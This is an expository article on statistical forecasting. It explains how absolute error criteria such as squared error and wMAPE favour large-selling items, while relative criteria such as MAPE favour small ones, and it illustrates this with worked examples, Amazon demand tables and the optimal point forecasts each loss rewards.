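# Choosing a fitting loss when sales data span several orders of magnitude: absolute, relative and combined error criteria

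## How a loss fits a model to sales of very different sizes

A loss function is a formula that turns a model's errors into a single number, which is smaller when the model matches the data better. Forecasters fit a model by choosing the version with the lowest loss on past sales. Different loss functions mostly lead to similar models when all the sales figures are of similar size, so the choice gets little attention. But if one product sells five units a year and another sells fifty thousand, two reasonable losses can produce very different forecasts. An analyst who accepts a software package's default loss is then deciding, perhaps without noticing, which products the model will forecast well.

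### Fitting a model and judging its forecasts

*Least squares data fitting* (Vandenberghe, 2024) considers a quantity y that depends on another quantity x through an unknown function. The analyst has some idea of the function's general form, and fitting means approximating the function from observations. The parameters are the numbers that the general form does not specify. Suppose a shop expects every product to sell b times what it sold last year. Its model is f = b x, where x is last year's sales, f is the forecast and the growth factor b is the only parameter.

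Suppose three products sold 100, 200 and 300 units last year, and 110, 230 and 320 this year. The model's forecast, f, is b times last year's sales, and the residual is y − f, where y is this year's actual sales. With b = 1 the residuals are 10, 30 and 20 units. With b = 1.1 they are 0, 10 and −10. The most common loss is the sum of the squared residuals, which is 1,400 for b = 1, 200 for b = 1.1 and 1,800 for b = 1.2. This loss is smallest, about 193, at b ≈ 1.093, so the fitted model uses that value. Other losses would give a slightly different b, since the three products grew by similar factors (1.10, 1.15 and 1.07).

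Most losses are a sum or average of one term per observation. Statisticians call the resulting fits M-estimators. These belong to a wider class, the extremum estimators, which also includes fits from losses that do not split into one term per observation (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026, *Kling-Gupta linear regression*).

After fitting a model, the forecaster measures its accuracy on sales that played no part in the fit. The accuracy measure need not be the loss used for fitting. *Fashion Retail* (2019), a study of demand for new clothing items, fits its models by squared error on the logarithm of sales, because log sales looked roughly bell-shaped, but judges the forecasts by the sum of absolute errors divided by total sales. *A multi-series framework for demand forecasts in E-commerce* (2019) distinguishes "learning metrics" from "evaluation metrics". It fits with a Poisson loss, which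 comes from a probability model for counts, partly because this loss limits the effect of outliers, and it judges the forecasts by squared and absolute errors multiplied by each product's price.

The usual advice is instead to fit and evaluate a model with the same function. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends this, and where a business or competition has already fixed the measure, it recommends using that one. There is a good argument for this advice, which is that a model that is best by one criterion need not be best by another. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove this for two scores that hydrologists use on river-flow models. One is a rescaled mean squared error, and the other rewards forecasts that match the average and spread of the data and correlate with it. No estimator maximises both, so a model fitted to maximise one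 falls short of the maximum on the other. For the same reason, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, object to papers that rank models by mean absolute error when only the paper's own model was trained to minimise it.

Differences of scale make the choice of measure matter more. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) compares two forecasters, Glenn and Bob, on two tasks of different scale. Each does better than the other on one task, by the same margin. Applying three losses to the same results leads to three different conclusions about who did best overall.

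### Where the wide range comes from

Sales can span several orders of magnitude within a single series. If a product sells 30 units in its first month and sales double every month, monthly sales first exceed a million in month 17, and that month accounts for about half of everything sold since the launch. A model of the whole history has to use the same parameters to fit months with dozens of sales and months with hundreds of thousands.

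More often, the wide range is between products. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, describes a retailer with one product that sells tens of units a month and another that sells thousands. Forecast errors are typically of the same order of magnitude as the sales, so if the retailer picks a forecasting method by its mean absolute error over both products, the fast seller determines the choice. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) also notes that mean absolute error grows with the size of the predictions. A mean absolute error of 15 units would be excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 and poor for one that sells 30.

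One product's sales can affect the fit for another only if the model shares parameters between them. Hewamalage and colleagues distinguish local models, which have separate parameters for each series, from global models, which share one set of parameters across all series. With local models, a large seller therefore cannot distort the fit for a small one. With a global model, every series adds terms to the same loss, so improving the fit for one product may worsen it for another.

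Large retailers use global models on data with a very wide range. In *SPADE-S*, Wolff, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe three collections of demand series at Amazon and sort the series by units sold over the preceding year.

| Units in the past year | Worldwide online listings (about 700 million series) | Products by geographic area (about 100 million) | Products by store (about 3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
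| 0 | 63.7% | 90% | 9.62% |
| up to 2 | 12.7% | 5.7% | 5.71% |
| over 2, up to 52 | 17.3% | 3.7% | 43.40% |
| over 52, up to 365 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 29.32% |
| over 365, up to 10,000 | 1.6% | 0.07% | 11.77% |
| over 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0007% | 0.18% |

The top band starts at 5,000 times the upper limit of the lowest band with any sales. Among the worldwide listings, the top band makes up 0.05 per cent of the series, which is some 350,000, compared with roughly 89 million that sold one or two units in the year. In the data by geographic area, the top band holds only about 700 series out of 100 million. The store data are less lopsided because a shop has little reason to keep shelf space for things that hardly sell, but the bands still run from zero to over 10,000.

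### Scatter in units and scatter in percent

Even a model with the right parameters won't predict sales exactly, because sales also depend on weather, chance and other factors the model leaves out. Statisticians call this leftover variation noise. Noise is additive if its scatter is the same number of units at every sales level, and multiplicative if its scatter is the same percentage of sales.

Suppose a model correctly expects 20 units for one product and 20,000 for another. Under additive noise of about 5 units, the small product sells between 15 and 25 and the large one between 19,995 and 20,005. Under multiplicative noise of 25 per cent, the small product again sells between 15 and 25, but the large one sells between 15,000 and 25,000. We therefore can't tell which kind of noise is present from the small product's sales alone. For the large product, a miss of 1,000 units is ordinary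 under multiplicative noise, but under additive noise it would mean the model is wrong.

*Some notes on fitting data* (Deserno, 2004) shows that a loss that does not suit the noise can produce a bad fit. Deserno's data follow the curve y = 2x³ with multiplicative noise, so on logarithmic axes the points scatter evenly along a straight line. He first fitted a power curve to the data directly, by squared error, and the result was so far off that he saw no point in looking at the parameter values. The squared residuals at the right-hand end, where y is largest, outweighed all the others. Deserno explains that although the points there follow the same law, a fit that depends mainly on them rests on far fewer points, so noise influences it more and the curve can be badly wrong elsewhere. When he fitted the logarithms instead, he got an exponent of about 2.87, reasonably close to the true 3.

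Deserno adds that the kind of noise depends on the data and has to be checked in each case. A simple check is to plot the residuals against the fitted values. *Evaluating the regression model*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, says the plot should show no pattern. A pattern, such as a fan that widens to the right, suggests that the variance is not constant (heteroscedasticity).

### Two reasons to give observations different weights

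A forecaster can change the influence of an observation by multiplying its term in the loss by a weight w, which changes the sum of squares to Σ w (y − f)². Shalizi (2024), in *Moving Beyond Conditional Expectations*, lists several reasons for weighting. Two of them matter here and are easy to confuse because both lead to the same formula.

He calls the first "focusing accuracy". Larger weights pull the fit towards the observations where errors do more harm. *Error measures* suggests a product's cost or its profit margin as a measure of importance, and the e-commerce researchers used price in their evaluation. Large sellers often deserve extra weight on these grounds. Wolff and colleagues point out that in their data by geographic area the fastest sellers make up less than 0.01 per cent of the series, yet running out of one can cost a lot of money and annoy many customers. They also warn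 that if a single model for a whole company favours whatever already sells well, it may lose accuracy on new items and in emerging markets. *Error measures* similarly notes that slow sellers may matter as much as fast ones or more.

Shalizi's other reason is "discounting imprecision". Ordinary least squares, which minimises the plain sum of squares, assumes that each data point gives equally precise information, as NIST's *Weighted Least Squares Regression* puts it. Noisier points give less information about the parameters and should count for less. When the noise variance σ² of each observation is known, the best weight is 1/σ². Shalizi simulated 100 points around the line y = 3 − 2x, with noise that grew quickly away from x = 0. Over many repetitions, the standard error of the estimated slope was 0.52 with plain least squares and 0.23 with weights that shrank as the noise grew.

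The business must decide how important each product is, and no sales record can prove that decision wrong, whereas noise can be estimated from data. Importance and noise may also call for opposite weightings. A product that sells 20,000 units with 25 per cent noise may be the most valuable item in the catalogue and also have the noisiest sales when measured in units.

The choice of loss matters even more when the model is misspecified, a general point for which *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) cites work by the econometrician Andrew Patton. Shalizi shows that if the true relation is linear, weighted least squares is correct on average whatever the weights, provided they do not depend on the noise. Poor weights then only make the estimates less precise. If the model is wrong, there is no true parameter to recover, and the weights determine which wrong answer the fit gives.

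### Four items and one growth factor

For example, suppose four items sold 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units last year and 20, 150, 1,000 and 8,000 this year. The model is again f = b x, with one growth factor b for all four items. Their actual growth factors were 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so no single b fits them all. The table gives the residuals for four candidate values of b in units, with the percentage of actual sales in brackets.

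| Last year, x | This year, y | Growth, y/x | b = 0.8 | b = 1.0 | b = 1.5 | b = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) | 0 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 70 (47%) | 50 (33%) | 0 | −50 (−33%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 200 (20%) | 0 | −500 (−50%) | −1,000 (−100%) |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0 | −2,000 (−25%) | −7,000 (−87.5%) | −12,000 (−150%) |

Even whether sales went up depends on the measure, and two measures are defensible here. Total sales fell from 11,110 units to 9,170, a factor of 0.83, but the average of the four growth factors is 1.33. Someone planning warehouse space would probably want the first figure, and someone asking how a typical item did would want the second.

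A better model would ease the conflict. Growth here declines steadily with size, and a second parameter could capture much of that decline. Wolff and colleagues likewise say that the built-in preference for large series becomes a problem if the model lacks the capacity to describe series of such different sizes. But the series in a real catalogue differ in more ways than a few parameters can describe, so some error always remains, and the choice of loss affects which series it falls on.

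The distribution is easy to read because the model has only one parameter, b. For any loss that rises whenever a forecast moves further from actual sales, the best b lies between 0.8 and 2.0. A value near 0.8 means that the 10,000-unit item has almost entirely determined the fit, and the forecast for the smallest item is then 8 units, although it sold 20. At b = 2.0, the forecast for the smallest item is exactly right, but the forecast for the largest is 20,000 units, two and a half times what it sold.

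## Why absolute criteria favour large values and relative criteria favour small ones

The growth factor for the four items lies between 0.8 and 2.0, at a point that depends on how much each item's error adds to the loss. For most common losses, a short formula gives its value.

### The weight hidden in a loss

Wolff and colleagues start from the relative error r = (f − y) / y, which is the miss as a fraction of actual sales. A forecast of 11 for an item that sold 10 has r = 0.1. They then consider losses that split into two factors:

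loss = g(y) × h(r)

Here g depends only on actual sales and h only on the relative error. If a model misses every item by the same percentage, h(r) is the same for all items, and their terms in the loss differ only through g(y). So g(y) is the weight of an observation. The weight of a series is the sum of g(y) over its history, and if g rises with y, series with larger sales have more influence on the fit.

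Finding g takes one line per loss, because the residual in units is always r times y, apart from its sign.

- Squared error is r²y², so g(y) = y².
- Absolute error is |r|y, so g(y) = y.
- Quantile loss charges q for each unit by which a forecast is too low and 1 − q for each unit by which it is too high. Forecasters use it to predict, say, the level that sales will stay below nine times out of ten (q = 0.9). The charge depends only on the direction of the miss, so again g(y) = y.
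- Absolute and squared percentage errors are |r| and r². Dividing by y has removed the size, so g(y) = 1.

The error relative to the forecast, |y − f| / f, also has g(y) = 1 because it equals |r| / (1 + r), which does not depend on y.

Suppose a model's forecasts are all 10 per cent too high. The error is 1 unit for an item that sells 10 units and 1,000 units for an item that sells 10,000. The absolute errors differ by a factor of 1,000 and the squared errors by a factor of a million. A forecaster who minimises squared error would therefore accept much worse forecasts for thousands of small items in return for a slightly better forecast for the large one.

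This has misled people in practice. The M-competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. As *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* recounts, Arnold Zellner claimed in 1986 that the Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. Two years later, Chris Chatfield showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the ranking by that measure.

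Forecasting a whole probability distribution instead of a single number doesn't necessarily remove the emphasis on large values. Wolff and colleagues show that the continuous ranked probability score, a common loss for such forecasts, also has g(y) = y if the spread of the forecast distribution is a fixed percentage of sales.

Sampling of the training data also affects the weights. A series drawn twice as often counts twice as much, so the effective weight is the sampling frequency times g(y). With quantile loss and sampling in proportion to sales, the effective weight is y². Wolff and colleagues found that purely random sampling made forecasts too low for large series in Amazon's worldwide listings. They also compared sampling in proportion to size only among the largest fifth of series with sampling in proportion to size throughout. The second scheme improved the forecasts for most sellers,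 but its high-end forecasts were far too high for series with no sales in the past year. Because these series make up more than 60 per cent of the listings, the forecasts as a whole became too high.

### The same miss in units

The factorisation compares items with equal percentage errors. When two items have the same error in units, absolute criteria penalise them equally, but relative criteria penalise the item with smaller sales more. An error of one unit is 10 per cent of 10 but 0.01 per cent of 10,000. The table compares an item that sells 10,000 with an item that sells 10.

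| Loss | g(y) | Both missed by 10%: the large item counts | Both missed by one unit: the large item counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | y² | 1,000,000 times as much | the same |
| Absolute error | y | 1,000 times as much | the same |
| Absolute percentage error | 1 | the same | 1/1,000 as much |
| Squared percentage error | 1 | the same | 1/1,000,000 as much |

Actual errors usually fall between the two cases. They grow with sales, but less than proportionally, partly because chance matters more for slow sellers. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, an article by the forecasting-software vendor Blue Yonder, simulates products whose true average sales the forecaster knows. Sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent purchases. Forecasting the true average gives a MAPE of 31 per cent for a product that sells an average of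 10 a day and 8 per cent for one that sells 100. The slow seller adds almost four times as much to the average percentage error, even though the forecaster knows the exact sales distribution of both products. When errors behave like this, absolute criteria still favour large items and relative criteria still favour small ones, but less strongly than in the extreme cases in the table. Losses with weights between those of squared error and squared percentage error can balance large and small items.

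Even if a relative criterion weights every item equally, it can also favour small values because small items may be far more numerous. If a model misses all of Amazon's worldwide listings by the same percentage, the 89 million series that sold one or two units in a year together count roughly 250 times as much under a percentage loss as the 350,000 that sold over 10,000. Under absolute error, weight is proportional to units sold. The high sellers sold at least 3.5 billion units in total and the low sellers at most 178 million, so the high sellers count at least 19 times as much.

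If small items dominate the percentage loss only because there are many of them, the analyst can keep that loss and give each size band a fixed share of the total weight. This does not help much if the smallest items within a band dominate because a miss of one or two units is a large percentage of their sales.

### Least squares percentage regression

The simplest relative counterpart of least squares is to minimise the sum of squared percentage errors, Σ ((y − f) / y)². Tofallis (2008), in *Least Squares Percentage Regression*, gives an exact solution for any model that is linear in its parameters. Let X be the table of explanatory variables, with one row per observation, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the values 1/y. The coefficients are then

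b = (XᵀD²X)⁻¹ XᵀD²y

Without D, this would be the usual least squares formula. D² holds the values 1/y², so percentage regression is weighted least squares with w = 1/y². Tofallis describes the weights as 1/y because he applies them to the residuals before squaring. Most statistics packages apply weights to the squared residuals, so an analyst usually has to enter 1/y².

For a straight line y = a + bx, dividing every term by y gives 1 = a(1/y) + b(x/y) plus the relative error. The analyst then regresses a column of ones on columns of 1/y and x/y, without a constant term. Tofallis points out that even a spreadsheet can do this. For the one-parameter model f = bx, the solution is b = Σ(x/y) / Σ(x/y)².

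With an intercept, the residuals of an ordinary least squares line sum to zero, and the line passes through the average of the data. In percentage regression the sum of (y − f) / y² is zero instead, and the line passes through an average with weights 1/y². For the four-item example, the ordinary average is at x = 2,777.5 and y = 2,292.5. The weighted average is at about x = 12 and y = 22.7, right beside the smallest item. Adding an intercept to the growth model therefore makes the difference between the two fits very visible:

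| Item (last year's sales) | Actual | Least squares, f = 93.3 + 0.792x | Percentage regression, f = 11.4 + 0.942x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 101 | 21 |
| 100 | 150 | 172 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 885 | 954 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,011 | 9,433 |

An intercept adds the same number of units to every forecast. Least squares sets it to about 93, which hardly matters for the large items but is more than four times the sales of the smallest. Percentage regression forecasts the smallest item almost exactly but overestimates the largest by 18 per cent.

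In one example, Tofallis predicts the sales of 18 US industries, which range from $6.4 billion to $294 billion, from their spending on research and development. Ordinary least squares gives an intercept of about $44 billion, nearly seven times the sales of the smallest industry. The MAPE is 105 per cent, and three industries have errors above 200 per cent. Percentage regression gives an intercept of $8.8 billion, a MAPE of 38.5 per cent and no error above 83 per cent.

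That is a big improvement, but a line fitted to percentage errors is bound to do well on a percentage measure. When the predictions for all 18 industries are added up, the least squares line reproduces the actual total of $1.62 trillion, as any least squares line with an intercept does. The percentage regression line predicts $1.14 trillion, which is 29 per cent too low. The least squares line is therefore much better for estimating the total, even though its MAPE is 105 per cent.

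Tofallis notes that the weights 1/y² are also unusual in that they depend on the quantity being predicted, and therefore on its noise, so weighted least squares is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average. An item that sells badly by chance gets a larger weight, which tends to pull the forecasts down.

Fitting by absolute percentage errors is older than fitting by squared ones. Tofallis cites a 1977 article by Subhash Narula and John Wellington on linear regression with the minimum sum of relative errors. Minimising this sum is the same as minimising MAPE, which is absolute error with weights 1/y, so any program for weighted absolute-error regression can do it. Tofallis objects that there is no formula for the coefficients, so the analyst has to solve a linear programming problem, and that the solution may not be unique. For example, if one product's sales stay the same and two other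 products' sales double, every growth factor from 1 to 2 gives the same minimum MAPE of 33.3 per cent. The lack of a formula matters little on a modern computer. A tie between such different forecasts can matter more, though ties become less likely with many items and varied growth factors.

### When actual sales are zero

A percentage error is undefined when actual sales are zero. In Amazon's worldwide listings, this would rule out 63.7 per cent of the series, even with sales totalled over a full year. Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*, argues that the measure has become more of a problem as companies forecast smaller quantities, such as one product's sales in one shop on one day.

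**Leaving out the zeros.** *Error measures* objects that leaving out periods with zero sales ignores the forecasts for those periods, although a production plan based on a forecast of 1,000 would cost far more than one based on 100. It can also produce absurd forecasts. Blue Yonder considers a product that sells on average once every 100 days. Without the zeros, nearly every remaining day has sales of exactly one unit, so the daily forecast with the lowest MAPE is 1. That is 100 times the true average, and a shop that restocked to that forecast would fill up with unsold goods.

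Replacing zeros with a small number makes it possible to compute percentage errors, but the arbitrary replacement determines how much weight those observations get. If an analyst replaces 0 with 0.1 and minimises squared percentage errors, a one-unit miss on that observation counts 10,000 times as much as a one-unit miss on an observation of 10. With 0.01, it would count a million times as much.

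Dividing the error by the forecast instead of by actual sales makes division by zero less common, because forecasts are less often zero than sales are. But if nothing sells, the error is 100 per cent of the forecast, whether the forecast was 1 or 1,000. There is also a problem when sales are positive. Tofallis quotes Matthew Goldberg and Anduin Touw, who point out that inflating the predictions makes these percentage errors smaller while the fit gets worse.

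The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and the forecast. *Error measures* shows that if actual sales are zero, the error is 200 per cent for any positive forecast, so these observations don't help to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposes a new version of sMAPE meant to cope better with both large values and series that contain many zeros. The choice of repair affects both the MAPE and the optimal forecasts, as Kolassa (2023) argues in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*. Two analysts who both report minimising MAPE may have minimised quite different losses if their data contained zeros.

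### Why wMAPE is an absolute criterion

The weighted mean absolute percentage error, or wMAPE, avoids most of these difficulties. It is the total absolute error divided by total sales, so it is undefined only if nothing sold at all. Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*, explain that one can also read it as a weighted mean of percentage errors. With each item's actual sales as its weight,

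wMAPE = Σ y × (|y − f| / y) / Σ y = Σ |y − f| / Σ y

In wMAPE, the weight y cancels the division by y and leaves the absolute error. The denominator, total sales, does not depend on the model's parameters, so minimising wMAPE gives the same model as minimising total absolute error, with g(y) = y and the same emphasis on large items. Expressing the error as a percentage makes it easier to read but does not change the fit. Wolff and colleagues use the same fact when they evaluate their forecasts by total quantile loss divided by total sales but train the model on the numerator alone.

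The two percentages can differ widely for the same four items. At b = 0.8 the MAPE is 31.7 per cent and the wMAPE is 3.1 per cent. At b = 1.0 the MAPE falls to 27.1 per cent, but the wMAPE rises to 22.5 per cent because the largest item's forecast is now 2,000 units too high. An analyst could therefore defend either growth factor by reporting "the percentage error" without saying which one.

All this assumes a single ratio over all items. Averaging separate ratios for each series is a different criterion, because it divides each series by its own sales level.

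*Fashion Retail* chose wMAPE partly to tolerate less error on items with higher sales, which it does. The other aim was to penalise over-forecasting more heavily, since an unsold item of clothing costs more than a missed sale. The paper notes that under-forecasting can never push wMAPE above 100 per cent, whereas over-forecasting can raise it without limit. But wMAPE still penalises an excess unit and a missing one equally, because each adds one unit to the numerator. Quantile loss can represent the difference in cost directly.

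### Five criteria, five growth factors

For the model f = bx, each criterion combines the four growth factors (2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8) into a single b by a weighted average or a weighted median. A weighted median is the growth factor at which the cumulative weight, counting up from the smallest factor, first reaches half the total. The table labels each item by last year's sales and gives its share of the weight.

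| Criterion | How it combines the growth factors | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean, weights x² | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | 0.802 |
| Absolute error, wMAPE | median, weights x | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 0.800 |
| MAPE | median, weights x/y | 15% | 20% | 29% | 37% | 1.000 |
| Squared error relative to the actual | mean, weights (x/y)² | 8% | 14% | 31% | 48% | 1.049 |
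| Squared error relative to the forecast | mean, weights y/x | 38% | 28% | 19% | 15% | 1.489 |

Under both absolute criteria, the largest item practically determines b. Absolute error does not prevent this, even though people often recommend it as more robust because it does not square large residuals. With 90 per cent of the weight on one item, the weighted median is that item's growth factor.

None of the relative criteria gives a value near 2.0, because the forecast bx is proportional to size, so a change in b shifts every forecast by the same percentage. This is why the smallest item does not dominate here, although it did when the line had an intercept. How strongly a relative criterion favours small values therefore depends on the model as well as the loss.

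In this example, even MAPE and the squared error relative to the actual give the largest item the most weight, not because of its size but because it has the lowest growth, which makes the weights x/y and (x/y)² greatest. Dividing by the forecast instead gives the most weight to the item with the highest growth. Both squared relative criteria have g(y) = 1, but g describes only the influence of size, and they lead to growth factors of 1.049 and 1.489. They differ in h(r), which determines how a criterion treats forecasts that are too high compared with forecasts that are too low.

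The total forecast also differs between criteria. Actual sales were 9,170 units, while the total forecast is 8,911 with squared error, 11,110 with MAPE, 11,655 with squared error relative to the actual and 16,539 with squared error relative to the forecast.

### The footwear study

In *An Exponential Factorization Machine with Percentage Error Minimization to Retail Sales Forecasting*, Li, Cheang and colleagues (2020) compared an absolute loss, squared error, with a relative one, squared percentage error, on sales data from a Singapore retailer of women's shoes. The retailer had to order new styles six months before launch and sold each for eleven weeks. Their model predicts sales from attributes such as colour and heel height and from interactions between pairs of attributes. They fitted it separately with each loss and tested both versions on later launches in three product classes. The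 table shows the results for individual shops.

| Product class | MAPE, percentage fit | MAPE, squared-error fit | Mean absolute error, percentage fit | Mean absolute error, squared-error fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69-y6 | 4.55% | 5.15% | 1.59 | 2.49 |
| p-1 | 5.55% | 7.97% | 3.32 | 3.01 |
| x-9w | 5.42% | 8.14% | 3.44 | 3.22 |

The percentage fit had the lower MAPE in all three classes. The squared-error fit had the lower mean absolute error in two of them, and in all three when the researchers added up each shoe's sales over all shops. As expected, plots of forecasts against actual sales showed that the percentage fit was more accurate for small sales and the squared-error fit for large ones. The percentage fit was below actual sales for 53 to 64 per cent of the training observations, compared with 42 to 48 per cent for the squared-error fit.

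The study is weaker evidence about very wide ranges, because the largest sales figure in each class was only about 20 to 48 times the smallest and the researchers left out every combination of shoe and shop with zero sales. The two versions also used different attributes, because the selection procedure used the same loss as the fit. In the training data for class x-9w, the squared-error version even had the lower squared percentage error, so the loss was not the only difference between the versions.

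Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the two fits can differ. Let M be the largest actual value divided by the smallest. A model that minimises squared percentage error then has at most M² times the lowest possible squared error, and the reverse also holds. This is because squared percentage error divides each squared residual by y², which lies between the smallest and largest squared actual values. If all actual values are equal, M is 1 and the two fits have the same loss.

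They call the bound quite loose, and it is loose for the four items. M is 400, so the bound is 160,000, but the actual ratio is about 139. Squared error is roughly 45,000 at b = 0.802 and 6.2 million at b = 1.049. Moving from b = 1.049 to b = 0.802 raises the squared percentage error by only 48 per cent. For these items, then, the percentage fit increases the absolute error proportionally far more than the absolute fit increases the percentage error. This doesn't favour either fit, because the two losses have different units and a 139-fold increase in one may matter less to the business than a 48 per cent increase in the other.

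### When each kind of criterion is appropriate

Absolute criteria suit decisions that depend on totals, such as how much warehouse space, cash or transport a company needs. A thousand unsold units take up the same space whether they belong to one product or to fifty. Absolute criteria also suit decisions about revenue, especially when errors are weighted by price. Blue Yonder argues that losing 5 per cent of sales is merely inconvenient for a marginal product but can be dramatic for the best seller. It adds that a 10 per cent miss may be bad luck for a product that sells ten a day but suggests a faulty forecast for one that sells 10,000.

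Relative criteria are better if each item matters regardless of its size. Blue Yonder's example is forecasting national income for use in policies that should work equally well in every country. US output is about $25 trillion and Tuvalu's about $66 million. Suppose one model is off by 3 per cent for the United States and 200 per cent for Tuvalu, and another by 4 per cent and 10 per cent. The first model has a much smaller total error in dollars, because one percentage point of US output is worth about 2,000 times as much as the improvement for Tuvalu. But its forecast for Tuvalu is useless, while the second model is nearly as good for the United States.

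A company may want to treat its markets the same way. The manager of a newly opened market needs a usable forecast for that market, however accurate the forecasts are elsewhere. Wolff and colleagues, who warn about new items and emerging markets, add that the bias of an absolute loss can reinforce itself. Sales of new products start small, so a company that judges its forecasts only by total units may not notice the bias until it has ordered badly for many of these products.

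A similar problem arises within a single series when sales grow quickly, as with the product whose sales double every month, from 30 units to about two million in month 17. If a model misses every month by the same percentage, the latest month accounts for three quarters of the total squared error and the latest two months for 94 per cent. The estimated growth rate then depends almost entirely on those two months, and a stock shortage or a promotion in either of them could distort it badly. With percentage errors, all 17 months count equally, so the fit uses the whole history, but it gives full weight to early months in which chance has a much larger relative effect. If purchases are independent, chance alone would typically move sales of 30 units by about 18 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for sales of two million.

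## Which point forecast each loss rewards

The weight g(y) describes how strongly each item influences the fit once its sales are known. But forecasters must choose a number before then, and two items that look identical beforehand may sell very different amounts. The best single number to represent all the possible outcomes depends on the loss.

*Error measures* illustrates this with an ordinary die. The average roll is 3.5, and always predicting 3.5 gives a long-run MAPE of 71 per cent. Predicting 4 raises it to 81 per cent, but predicting 3 lowers it to 61 per cent and predicting 2 lowers it to 52 per cent, the minimum. Lower forecasts reduce the MAPE because the same miss is a larger percentage of a small roll. A forecast of 3.5 misses both a 1 and a 6 by 2.5 points, but the error is 250 per cent for the 1 and only 42 per cent for the 6.

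### The optimal point forecast

Let Y be the unknown sales of an item and L(f, y) the loss when the forecast is f and actual sales are y. The expected loss, E[L(f, Y)], is the average loss over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The optimal point forecast is the f that minimizes this expected loss.

This definition also applies to fitting. If many items had the same sales last year and the model has no other input, it gives them all the same forecast, and their average loss approximates the expected loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fitted forecast approaches the optimal point forecast at every level of last year's sales.

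For squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

The forecast does not affect the variance, and the second part is zero when f = E[Y]. The optimal forecast is therefore the mean.

Expected absolute error is lowest at the median. Raising the forecast f by a small step reduces the error by that step for every outcome above f and increases it by the same step for every outcome below f, so it lowers the expected error only while more than half of the probability lies above f. For the die, every forecast from 3 to 4 is equally good.

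The mean and median are the same for a symmetric distribution, but sales are often skewed because they can't fall below zero and can rise to many times their usual level. Slow sellers are an extreme case. Suppose a product sells 30 units in an average year and its weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution. It then sells nothing in 56 per cent of weeks, so the median is zero. A forecaster who minimises absolute error would predict zero for every week, and anyone who added up those forecasts would order no stock. The same happens for any product with Poisson sales that average less than about 0.69 units per period. *Error measures* points out that wMAPE has the same flaw, since it is only a rescaled absolute error, whereas squared error still leads to the mean.

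### Reweighting the outcomes

The expected absolute percentage error is a sum over the possible outcomes:

E[|Y − f| / Y] = Σ p(y) × (1/y) × |y − f|

Let p(y) be the probability of selling y units. Dividing each p(y) by y and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a new distribution in which small outcomes are more likely. Minimising MAPE under the original distribution is the same as minimising absolute error under the new one, so the optimal forecast is the median of the new distribution. For the die, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The first weight is less than half of this total, but the first two add up to 1.5, which is more than half, so the median is 2.

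The absolute error relative to the forecast takes one more step, because f is now in the denominator:

|y − f| / f = y × |1/f − 1/y|

The weight is now y, and the other factor is the absolute error between two reciprocals. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of the outcomes but doesn't change which one is the median. The optimal forecast is therefore the median after multiplying each probability by y, which gives larger outcomes more weight and makes the forecast for the die 5.

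*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) treats both losses as members of one family, |1 − (y/f)^β|. The optimal forecast, called the β-median, is the median of the distribution after multiplying each probability by y^β and rescaling. MAPE has β = −1 and the error relative to the forecast has β = 1. As β approaches zero, the β-median approaches the ordinary median.

He also proves a more general result. If an analyst multiplies any loss by a weight w(y) that depends on the actual outcome, the optimal forecast is the same summary as before, applied to the distribution reweighted by w(y). Squared percentage error is squared error with w(y) = 1/y², so its optimal forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution:

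E[Y × 1/Y²] / E[1/Y²] = E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²]

Park and Stefanski (1998), in *Relative-error prediction*, had already derived this formula, which they illustrated by predicting gasoline sales in counties from their population. Percentage regression also estimates it. Jones, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Relative error prediction via kernel regression smoothers*, note that it is always smaller than the mean and that it requires both expectations to be finite. It cannot exceed the mean because the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E[1/Y²] is at least (E[1/Y])². The ratio E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²] is therefore at most 1 / E[1/Y], the harmonic mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean.

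If the squared error is relative to the forecast instead, the optimal forecast is E[Y²] / E[Y]. This equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, so it is too high whenever sales are uncertain.

These formulas also explain the weights in the four-item example, because each relative criterion applies its summary to the four growth factors. The only criterion missing from that example, absolute error relative to the forecast, gives 1.5, the median of the growth factors when each is weighted by its own value.

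### Six forecasts for the same product

Sales are lognormal if their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Suppose a product has lognormal sales with a median of 100 units, and the standard deviation of log sales is 1. About two thirds of the time, sales will be between 37 and 272 units.

If sales Y are lognormal with median m, and log sales have standard deviation σ, then multiplying the density by y^β and rescaling gives another lognormal with the same σ and median m·e^(βσ²). This new median is the β-median of Y. The other forecasts follow from E[Y^k] = m^k·e^(k²σ²/2).

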